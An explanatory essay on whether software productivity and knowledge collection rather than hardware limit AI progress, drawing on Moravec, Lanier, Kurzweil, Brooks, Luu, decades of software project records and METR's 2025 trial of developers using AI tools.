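# Software productivity and knowledge collection as limits on AI progress

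## The argument that software and knowledge, not hardware, set the pace of AI

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes hardware, software, and knowledge of the world, which people either write into the software or supply as data for it to learn from. Hardware has improved much faster than the other two. Moore's law strictly refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, but people commonly use the name for the fall in the price of calculation, which began well before the silicon chip. Many forecasters have used that trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a machine that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can. Their critics reply that computing power seldom limited progress. People write software and gather knowledge slowly, and the critics argue that faster chips do little to speed up either.

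### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced the forecast to two premises, which they found in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge:

1. Within several decades, progress in hardware will make more processing power than a human brain has available at a low price.
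2. Once that power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two more decades.

If both hold, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly leave the first premise alone and deny the second.

The best-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain comes from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and is based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, which Moravec expected home computers to reach before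 2030.

The figure is rough. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between columns of neurons in the cortex instead and got 10 billion MIPS. But if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing by then, a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years.

Moravec supported the second premise with the history of computing. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because AI laboratories had moved from a few of the largest machines to many cheap ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. On this account, AI had stalled for thirty years because the computing power available to its programs had not grown.

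The economist Robin Hanson suspected a selection effect. The fields where performance had tracked hardware (chess, image analysis, speech, handwriting) were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on the amount of a program's knowledge, and they attributed slow progress to how much knowledge someone would have to encode. Hanson argued that if they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those problems.

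Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, though he still thought computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the time. In his toy model, a field with 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations gets enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If the field dismisses all but ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, it gets that power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because it makes the amount of experimentation by researchers a separate requirement that better hardware can't meet.

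Solomonoff and Vinge, the other two names on the list, also did not expect hardware alone to set the pace. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that hardware costs halve every four years and guessed that a machine with a brain's computing power would then cost ten million dollars. Yet he called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and put it anywhere from 1 to 50 years away, a range that hardware trends do not narrow. Vinge cautioned in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the software would probably be tricky, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had passed the brain. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter traced the revived optimism about AI to the belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and the more disputed belief that software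 would not be far behind.

### Lanier and Kurzweil, 2000 to 2001

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued against the second premise in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He complained that programmers were not getting much better at writing software as computers got much faster. If anything, he saw a "reverse Moore's Law", with programs growing slower and more bloated until they used up the added capacity of new machines.

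His main explanation was brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends" because a small error can stop a large program, so its parts must fit together exactly. As a program grows, more of it is old code that new code must work around, and programmers in a hurry tend to make the program harder for the next person to work on.

Lanier's example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. It had taken about an hour to run. Ten years later, on a laptop that was better in every respect, it ran overnight. One cause was that, for many algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. Another was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read the disks, so the connection now limited how fast the program could run.

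Lanier also disagreed with people who expected a learning program to grow large enough to rewrite the software underneath it. In every system he knew of, the layer that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to become owls. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), about a talk by the inventor, he added that computers getting bigger and faster did not show that computer science was improving exponentially too.

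Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, conceded that adequate hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" but disputed most of the rest of the argument. Programs respond slowly, he wrote, because users keep asking for more functions. In 1985 a speech recognition package with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000; by 2001 one with 100,000 words and better accuracy cost $50. He also held that programmers had become more productive. From forty years of writing software, he estimated that software productivity (useful software per hour of human work) doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors.

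Both men could accept those two doubling times and still disagree. After *t* years, software productivity has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/6) and hardware by a factor of 2^*t*.

| Years | Software productivity | Processor price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 64 times |
| 12 | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 18 | 8 times | about 262,000 times |
| 24 | 16 times | about 17 million times |

After 24 years the gap between the two trends is about a millionfold. Lanier could therefore truthfully say that software had not kept up, even though both trends were exponential, as Kurzweil said.

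Kurzweil based the six-year figure on his memory of his own firms, not on measurement. He recalled that three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had done in a year or more 25 years before. Twelve people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three or four people working for three months is about ten, so the gain is roughly fourteenfold. Doubling every six years gives an eighteenfold gain over the same period, which agrees with his recollection. Others were less hopeful. Frederick Brooks had argued in 1986 that no single technique would bring even a tenfold gain within a decade. The speech recognition example is weaker evidence, because speech programs had gained from faster processors as well as better software, and comparing prices and vocabularies does not separate the two.

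Kurzweil's forecast, however, depended little on programmers speeding up, because he claimed that people would not have to write most of the software. He expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software around 2030, and by his own estimate productivity would rise less than thirtyfold in that time. With the repetition taken out, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes by his count, less than Microsoft Word, yet it specifies a process that grows a brain. He concluded that a fairly small program could organise itself by learning. He expected the design to come from reverse engineering the brain, and he ruled out programming intelligence "link by link", as in Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. Today's leading AI systems came from self-organising neural networks, which he named as one of his own working methods, rather than from brain scanning.

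### Why a late breakthrough would be abrupt

At a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010, Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Sandberg examined how much advances in hardware had improved AI performance. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described the link as "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many domains. Hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved on anything like that scale.

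Edward Felten later showed, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power they used grew exponentially. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

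The straight-line rise in chess ratings is partly an effect of the Elo scale. A player 100 points ahead should score 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor of about 1.8. When a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Still, each equal step up the scale took another multiplication of computing power, which is a poor basis for expecting a billionfold better computer to be a billion times more intelligent.

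Shulman and Sandberg thought the real obstacle was a set of serial bottlenecks, steps that must finish before the next can start and that adding workers does not shorten. They named three. First, AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare. Second, much of the work does not scale with headcount, so 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot do better than 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten. Third, experiments take time to design and run, and researchers cannot move ahead until the results are in. Faster hardware most clearly helps with the third, at least where the experiment is itself a computation.

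*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a newer version of the first bottleneck. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already found some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicate text from web data and balancing model size against the amount of training data. Each further improvement takes more research than the last.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if software is the obstacle, AI would arrive late and suddenly. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI needs about the largest computer its makers can afford. That leaves no spare capacity for more copies, so growth can go only as fast as new hardware. If the software takes decades longer while hardware keeps improving, the computers available when it is found will be far more powerful than it needs. This surplus is a hardware overhang. On Kurzweil's dates, the software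 arrives ten years after the hardware. With computing power per dollar doubling every year, the money that bought enough hardware to run one brain in 2020 would buy enough to run 2^10, or about 1,000, by 2030. Sandberg concluded that societies would have little time to prepare or to make such systems docile.

The conclusion depends on nobody using the surplus hardware before the software breakthrough. If developers had used it to search for the software, the breakthrough would have come earlier, with less surplus left.

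### The limit in formal terms

The critics' position has a simple extreme form. Let *S*, *K* and *H* be the amounts of progress that the available software, knowledge and hardware would each support. If AI needs all three and none can replace another, then progress is

$$P = \min(S, K, H).$$

When *H* doubles every year, *S* doubles every six years, and *K* grows no slower than *S*, *S* eventually becomes the smallest of the three, whatever their starting values. From then on, *P* doubles every six years, and spending another million dollars on chips does not increase it.

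Real inputs usually replace one another to some degree. A laboratory short of computers can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe such cases with a formula in which a number ρ sets how easily one input stands in for another. With computers *C* and researchers *L*, given equal weight,

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

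If ρ is negative, the second term vanishes as the number of researchers grows without limit, and *P* levels off at a fixed multiple of *C*. For ρ = −0.2, the multiple is 2^5, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports nearly the same ceiling for that value, about 30 times the present pace of AI software progress even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. If ρ is positive, *P* has no ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the dividing line in the same place, though it uses the elasticity of substitution σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 exactly when ρ is below 0. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can measure directly. In this newer version of the argument, computers are the fixed input and researchers are plentiful.

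Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers the related case in which one part of a job speeds up and the rest does not. If a share *f* of the working time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, 90 of them spent writing code and 10 waiting for tests on real users. A tool that makes the coding ten times faster cuts it to 9 days. The project now takes 19 days, a gain of 5.3 times. Make the coding a hundred times faster and the project takes 10.9 days. Even with instant code it takes 10, so the gain can never exceed tenfold. Thorstad uses the same proportions against forecasts of runaway self-improvement: speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components, leave the rest, and it runs at most ten times faster. Strictly, the share that counts is time and not the number of components.

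The law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If code takes almost no time to write, a team may write five versions of a product and test only the most promising, in which case it gets more out of the fixed ten days than before.

### Programs that people write and programs that learn

Moravec's paper had already described programs that learn from examples, whereas Lanier pictured people writing software line by line. At the end of the 1980s, programs that read printed letters relied on feature detectors, small routines in which a programmer had described the parts of letter shapes. About ten times more computing power made it practical for a program to adjust itself using examples of letters, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything that way. Moravec attributed their success to having more settings than an overburdened programmer could tune.

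Current AI systems take this much further. Most are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Programmers write the code that defines the network and the procedure that adjusts its numbers. Running that procedure is called training. The network makes a prediction from an example, and the procedure compares the prediction with the right answer and moves every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the numbers encode a skill that no person wrote down or can simply read from them.

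The examples for a language model are text split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model learns to predict the next token. In a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without a right answer to copy, a person or program scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Compute is the calculation used to train, test or run an AI system.

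Machine learning changes the bottleneck on AI progress but does not remove it. The error of a trained network falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute, so more hardware does improve performance, which the evidence available in 2010 gave little reason to expect. But Thorstad points out that in the leading formulas for this effect, a shortage of any one input can limit the gains from the others. Developers now supply knowledge as training data, which somebody has to find or make.

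The meaning of "software" has widened accordingly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts better data and training environments as software advances, along with better algorithms and code. It also reverses Lanier's view of software as the slow input. Software could now improve faster than hardware, because developers can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

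### How the limit could fail

To show that a step limits AI, one needs to know how fast the step proceeds, whether faster computers would have sped it up, and whether machines have since taken it over. In 2000 the critics had a reasonable case on the first two points, but their argument is weakest on the third.

Machines could write the software, in which case the number of programmers would no longer matter much. The pace of AI would then depend on how long it takes to decide what to build, check it, and wait for experiments. Lanier partly anticipated this, as he thought many of the pressures that make software worse were systemic and might arise even if something other than people wrote the code.

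Machines could also learn from existing records. In 1985, Solomonoff thought that programming all the shifting meanings of English words into a computer was too much work for people to do well, and he wanted a machine that could read almost any text and learn its content. People had already written this material down over centuries for other reasons, so it did not have to be collected from scratch. This approach is limited to what people have recorded, and it stops helping when the records run out.

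Past that point an AI system might make its own data. A program can play millions of games against itself, or attempt mathematical problems and keep the solutions that pass a check. The method needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. Checking takes little computation in games and formal proofs, but finding out how a drug affects patients still requires giving it to them and waiting.

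Learners could also become more sample-efficient, meaning that they would need less data to reach a given skill. People learn to talk from far less language than language models train on, which is evidence that much better sample efficiency is possible. Finding such a learner is a research problem, subject to the bottlenecks that Shulman and Sandberg described. AI systems might do that research too, and if each improvement made the next one easier to find, they could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware. But these systems would still have to test their ideas on that hardware, which might then be the scarce input after all.

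## How fast people write software: forty-five years of project records

Kurzweil took his six-year doubling time from memory, but firms whose business is estimating software costs keep records. One of the largest collections belongs to Quantitative Software Management (QSM), which has gathered data on more than 14,400 finished projects since 1978.

### Code per hour since 1980

QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024) covers over 10,000 of these projects, all business systems for payroll, order entry, stock control and similar work that went into service in 1980 or later. Such systems suit a long comparison because their functions have stayed much the same while they have moved from mainframes to personal computers and then to the cloud.

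QSM counts only the lines of code that a team wrote or modified. Effort means all the skilled labour from setting requirements to release, including design, testing, documentation and management as well as coding. The table gives QSM's averages for each decade, except in the third row, which is the first row divided by the second.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and modified lines of code | 71,500 | 64,100 | 33,900 | 23,500 |
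| Effort (hours) | 17,328 | 14,079 | 8,454 | 9,213 |
| Lines per hour | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Team size (full-time staff) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Duration (months) | 16.5 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| QSM productivity index | 14.8 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 13.4 |

Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the amount of code in an average project fell by about two thirds, but the effort fell by only about half. New code per hour therefore fell by 38%, with nearly all of the decline after 2010.

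Counting lines of code may understate the productivity of later teams. COBOL, the business language that dominated the first two decades, is wordy, and a line of a newer language such as Java can do more. Function points avoid this problem by measuring a program's size by what it does for its users, such as the data it takes in, stores and reports, whatever language it is written in. By this measure the average project shrank by 59%, which works out to 23% fewer function points per hour. The 23% is a rough estimate because only some of the projects have a function-point count.

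QSM's own productivity index combines a project's size, effort and duration into a score from 0.1 to 40. It peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. QSM suspects that the peak was partly artificial, because many firms in the late 1990s were preparing old programs for the year 2000, and those large repair jobs needed little original design.

These records show nothing like Kurzweil's doubling every six years. The midpoints of the table's first and last decades are 30 years apart, long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold gain. At that rate, a programmer who averaged four lines an hour in 1985 would have averaged about 130 in 2015. Computers became many thousands of times faster over those 30 years, so faster hardware does not raise this measure by itself.

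### What the count leaves out

QSM's figures may be biased, because the company sells estimation tools, its clients volunteer the projects, and it accepts about 40% of what they send. Clients who keep good enough records to contribute are probably better organised than most software developers. But this selection mostly affects the level of productivity in every decade, so it is unlikely to hide a 32-fold rise.

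The omission of reused code is a more serious problem. A team that downloads a free library of ready-made routines has less code to write, which registers as a drop in output in QSM's count. It is also unclear how much reuse has grown. QSM reported in 2014 that the reused share of code had fallen from about 50% in the 1980s to about 35% in the 2000s. Five years later, Costantini's *Long Term Trends from 40 Years of Completed Software Project Data* reported a rise from about 40% to about 50% over the same decades. Between the two reports, QSM had added more projects to its data, some of them old.

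If the later figures are right, new code per hour in the 2019 data rose by 8% between the 1980s and the 2000s. Counting every reused line as much as a new one raises the gain to about 29%. Kurzweil's rate would give a tenfold increase over those 20 years.

Counting reused lines in full is too generous, but somebody still has to understand them and test them with the rest. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*, which reported gains in a decade when QSM's index was flat, used a compromise. It counted a new line as 1, a line with major modifications as 0.65, one with minor modifications as 0.35, a reused line as 0.15, an automatically generated line as 0.08 and a line carried over from an earlier version as 0.02. A program with 10,000 new lines and 90,000 reused ones has 10,000 lines by QSM's rule, 23,500 by the weighted rule and 100,000 by a plain count,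 so the choice of rule can change a team's apparent productivity tenfold.

The work has also changed. In QSM's records, the share of projects that built mostly new systems fell from 43% in the 1990s to 31% in the 2010s, while more teams converted or maintained old ones. QSM also finds that small projects are less productive than large ones on every measure it uses, so the move to smaller releases would lower the averages even if nobody had become worse at programming. Later software was also somewhat more reliable, which counts of lines or function points don't measure. In its first month of use, the median system ran for 3.5 days between defects in the 1980s and 5.4 days in the 2010s.

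### The Finnish records

An independent collection from Finland gives a more favourable picture. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, covers 602 projects from 32 companies, started between 1978 and 2003. The companies submitted their data to a Finnish firm in return for a discount on its benchmarking service, so they were volunteers too. But the firm's experts checked each project and recounted the function points in the older ones so that all the counts followed similar rules.

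Projects that started before 1995 delivered 0.177 function points per hour, and those that started from 1997 onwards delivered 0.233, a gain of about a third. Most of the early projects date from after 1985, so the two groups are roughly ten years apart. At that pace, productivity would double about every 24 years.

Premraj and colleagues then compared the years using a statistical model that accounted for project size, business sector, and whether the team was building something new or maintaining something old. Productivity improved until the early 1990s, got worse until about 1997, then improved more gently and levelled off. QSM's *Has Software Productivity Declined Over Time?* conflicts with the later improvement and levelling off, reporting that function points per person-month fell across 1,000 business projects that finished between 1996 and 2011.

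A difference in method may explain some of this. When Premraj and colleagues left business sector out of their model, the improvement after 1992 disappeared. Banks and insurers, the least productive sectors, had come to supply more of the projects, which hid the gains within each sector. QSM's averages by decade don't adjust for sector, so they could be hiding similar gains. But the Finnish data give less support to QSM's idea that small projects lower the averages. For new systems, effort rose almost exactly in proportion to size. Larger jobs took noticeably less effort per function point only in maintenance.

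The calendar year accounted for only about 8% of the variation in productivity between projects, while the company doing the work accounted for about 26%. Banking doubled its output per hour between the two periods, but manufacturing, already the most productive sector, did not improve. These gains were uneven, unlike those in processors, which improved for everyone at once.

Old code may be part of the reason. Boehm (2011) described a defence system that cost $100 million and took seven years, which its developers delivered in five successive versions, or builds. They produced over 300 lines of code per person-month for the first build but under 150 for the fifth, when they also had to repair and integrate the four earlier builds. Boehm calculated that productivity fell by an average of 19% from one build to the next. The customer's changing requirements contributed a good deal to this,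 so the case is extreme, but it fits Lanier's complaint that programmers spend more and more of their time working around existing code.

One of the two collections shows a small rise in productivity after the mid-1990s, and the other shows a small fall. Neither shows growth close to a doubling every six years.

### Adding people: OS/360 and Brooks's law

If each programmer's output hardly grows, a company in a hurry can try hiring more of them. IBM tried this in the 1960s with OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 mainframe computers. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project in 1964 and 1965, described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975, enlarged in 1995). At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360, including clerks and machine operators as well as programmers, and it took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. IBM delivered it late, at several times the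 expected cost. The system also used more memory than planned and ran poorly until IBM had released several more versions.

Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a rule now known as Brooks's law. He gave three reasons. Some steps must follow one another, debugging above all, and extra people do not shorten them. New people need training, which takes up the time of those who already know the job. And people whose parts of the program interact have to coordinate. If each of *n* people must coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

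$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is 45 for a team of ten and 499,500 for a team of 1,000.

His worked example starts with a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. They reach the first of four milestones after two months instead of one. If only that first part was underestimated, nine person-months remain, with two months left before the deadline. The manager calculates that finishing on time will take four and a half people and hires two more.

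One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers. Only two people do the planned work that month, so seven person-months remain at the end of it. The five trained people have one month left. They also have to divide the work into five parts instead of three, which wastes some of what they have done, and they need longer to test the parts together. Brooks estimated that the product would be just as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

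Brooks admitted that his law was a gross simplification. It concerns people who join a project late, and a project can still need a large team from the start. He estimated that 200 people would have needed 25 years to build OS/360, even if people and months were interchangeable. He also imagined a team of ten stars, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, with another sevenfold gain because a small team has less to coordinate. They would have needed about ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

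In QSM's experience, extra staff can shorten a small project, but on a large one they raise the cost, make quality much worse and save little or no time. This is good evidence for one of the serial bottlenecks that Shulman and Sandberg described in AI research, where adding people does not speed up results proportionately.

In *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argued that Brooks's law no longer holds for companies that build AI models. These companies have small teams and can improve their products by spending more on data and computing, without much hiring. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The article's main figure, from internal data, is that the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies. Revenue depends on prices and demand as well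 as on how much software employees write. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't refute Brooks's law, because adding programmers to a late project could still be as useless as ever at a company that buys computers instead.

### Essential and accidental work

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He expected many smaller improvements to add up to about tenfold, but by 1995 he thought this had been, if anything, too optimistic. He also thought software seemed slow to improve only because hardware had improved unusually fast, with a millionfold gain in performance for the price in 30 years that no other technology had matched.

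Brooks divides a programmer's work into two parts, using Aristotle's terms. Essential work is deciding exactly what the program should do and how its data, algorithms and functions fit together. Accidental work, by which he means incidental work, is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within the limits of a particular machine.

He thought four properties of software made the essential part hard, whatever tools people used. The first is complexity. Programmers merge parts that are alike, so a bigger program has more *different* parts, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the number of parts. The second is conformity. A payroll program has to follow tax rules and company customs that people made up, and there is no simpler law underneath to discover. The third is changeability. A successful program has to keep changing because users find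 new uses for it and it outlives the machine it was written for. The fourth is invisibility. A program has no shape in space that can be drawn like a floor plan, and a diagram of how data moves through it leaves out the order in which things happen.

The rest of the argument is Amdahl's law applied to programmers. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity doubles when *a* is one half, and rises tenfold only when *a* reaches nine tenths. Brooks believed that past advances had been so large because accidental work once took up most of a programmer's time, but each source of accidental work could be removed only once. High-level languages, which let people write something closer to algebra or English than to machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most accounts. Time-sharing let many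 programmers use one computer at once, so they no longer waited so long for a result that they forgot what they had been thinking.

Brooks thought slow computers were no longer much of an obstacle either. A machine ten times as fast would speed up compiling, the translation of a program into machine instructions, but programmers would still spend most of the day thinking. If he was right, faster hardware could not have raised software productivity much after 1986.

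The argument depends on the size of *a*, which Brooks had not measured. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), he put the accidental share at half or less and called this "my opinion, and that is all", adding that measurement could in principle settle the matter. He complained that productivity figures were hard to define and find, and those he had collected from colleagues varied widely. Capers Jones believed that structured methods had tripled productivity on equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart. Ed Yourdon had seen fivefold gains from workstations and software tools, while Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation improve tenfold in a decade. Brooks thought a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". That is a doubling about every 12 years, half as fast as Kurzweil's estimate but about twice as fast as the overall trend in the Finnish records.

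### Luu's objection

In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the software engineer Dan Luu says he thinks Brooks badly underestimated the share of programming work that is accidental. Luu puts it at far more than nine tenths of an ordinary day's programming and supports this with two tasks from work.

In one of them, Luu had to fetch log files (records of what programs did as they ran) from many machines and sort the contents. With a modern language and free libraries, the sorting program took a few minutes to write. In 1986, Luu would have had to write the text-matching code by hand, which would have taken an hour with luck. Code to copy the files reliably from so many machines would have taken more than ten times as long to write as it does today. Even the modern version was nearly all accidental work, because Luu could have used an existing search tool instead of writing a program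 if the logs had had a more uniform format.

The other task was to query a huge store of measurements of how efficiently a company's software was running, and plot the results. Each query used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. Luu estimated that a comparable query in 1986, scaled down to the processors of the day, would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, of which Cray made only 27. Luu argues that nobody in 1986 would have proposed such a task. Brooks could count only the accidental work in tasks that people were already attempting, so his estimate left out the accidental work that made other tasks unthinkable.

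The example also contradicts Brooks on hardware. Faster machines let programmers use simple methods that waste computing time but save programming time. Luu mentions spelling checkers, which were a serious engineering problem in the mid-1980s because computers were slow. Fast machines also make better tools possible, since developers can concentrate on what the tools should do instead of on fitting them into memory.

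Windows 2000 shows the same thing on a large project. About 5,000 people at Microsoft worked on it, including 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers. Their system for tracking code changes could not handle separate lines of work on a program of 30 million lines, so they copied the whole program and merged the copies by hand. The entire team could merge 100 changes on a good day and none on a bad one. Slow computers were also a major limit. Luu thinks better change tracking, better testing and faster machines, all of which have since arrived, could have sped up the work at least tenfold.

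Luu is right that Brooks didn't measure the accidental share of the work, and the two examples show that some tasks have become much more than ten times easier. But Luu didn't measure that share either, and two tasks from one engineer's job are a small sample. They are also modern tasks, the sort that modern tools are good at. Timing a 1986 payroll project with today's tools might show a much smaller gain, because much of that work was finding out how the company wanted to pay people.

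Project records show little improvement in productivity, even though tasks have become much easier. One reason is that the records cover only completed projects. When a job shrinks from three months to an afternoon, nobody enters it in the database, so the work that gets entered is whatever is still hard. People also respond to better tools by attempting more. For example, no team could have built Windows 2000 with the tools of 1986. Finally, much of what makes tasks easier is using software other people have written, which QSM does not count.

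Brooks considered that last effect the most important long-run trend in software. He recommended buying programs instead of writing them, and observed that using *n* copies of a program effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. Cheap hardware had encouraged companies to buy. A company that spent $2 million on a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program. A company with a $50,000 machine in the 1980s could not, so it bought a standard package and changed its payroll procedures to suit. Software productivity may therefore have grown enormously, if measured by what users get for each hour of programmers' work. For AI, the slow rate in the project records is most relevant to code that nobody else has written yet.

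### AI as a remedy

In 1986 many people expected AI to transform programming, but Brooks did not. He thought the techniques of the time were too specialised. He could not see how progress in recognising speech or images would change the way people programmed, since the difficulty lay in "deciding what to say, not saying it". He had more hope for expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. An expert system might suggest tests or likely causes of a fault, passing on the experience of the best programmers to the rest. But somebody would first have to find experts who could explain what they knew and turn that knowledge into rules, so the difficulty of collecting knowledge also limited this way of making programmers more productive.

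Brooks was most doubtful about "automatic programming", in which a computer writes a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and the ways to solve it are well known. He found it hard even to imagine extending it to ordinary software.

That was an understandable failure of foresight. Luu pointed out in 2020 that neural networks had become the best method for both speech and images. He thought a much better version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, might well help programmers. Language models now write ordinary programs from English descriptions.

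But Brooks's arithmetic does not depend on his forecast. QSM's *Let's Get Serious About Productivity* cites an estimate that writing code and testing its individual units take about 30% of the effort on a medium or large project. A tool that doubles the speed of that work saves 15% of the total effort, and one that makes it instant multiplies productivity by only about 1.4. Brooks's rule for schedules was a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing, so instant coding would make a project 1.2 times faster. To do much better, an AI system would have to take over a good part of the planning and testing as well.

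## Two trials of programmers with and without AI tools

Estimates of how programmers divide their time can show the most time that faster coding could save, but measuring the actual saving takes an experiment. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed down a group of experienced programmers.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

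For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

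On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent (an AI system that can search files, edit them and run commands by itself), with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then. METR compared the hours developers reported spending on each task, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

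Choosing the tasks in advance made it harder for AI to look useful just by producing more code. Developers produced 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they used AI, so counting lines would have favoured AI.

In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for that. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore decent evidence of a slowdown but weak evidence of its size.

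The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten or lengthen those times.

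### Why the tools slowed them down

A developer who used AI only when it helped could not have lost time by having the option, so misjudgement must be part of the reason for the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 20 factors and thought five were likely to have contributed, including over-optimism. The other four were that the developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

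Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Fewer than half of the 16 programmers had used it before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The evidence also counted against cheating, outdated models and the choice of statistical method as explanations. These conclusions are all tentative, because dividing 16 people into subgroups leaves very few in each.

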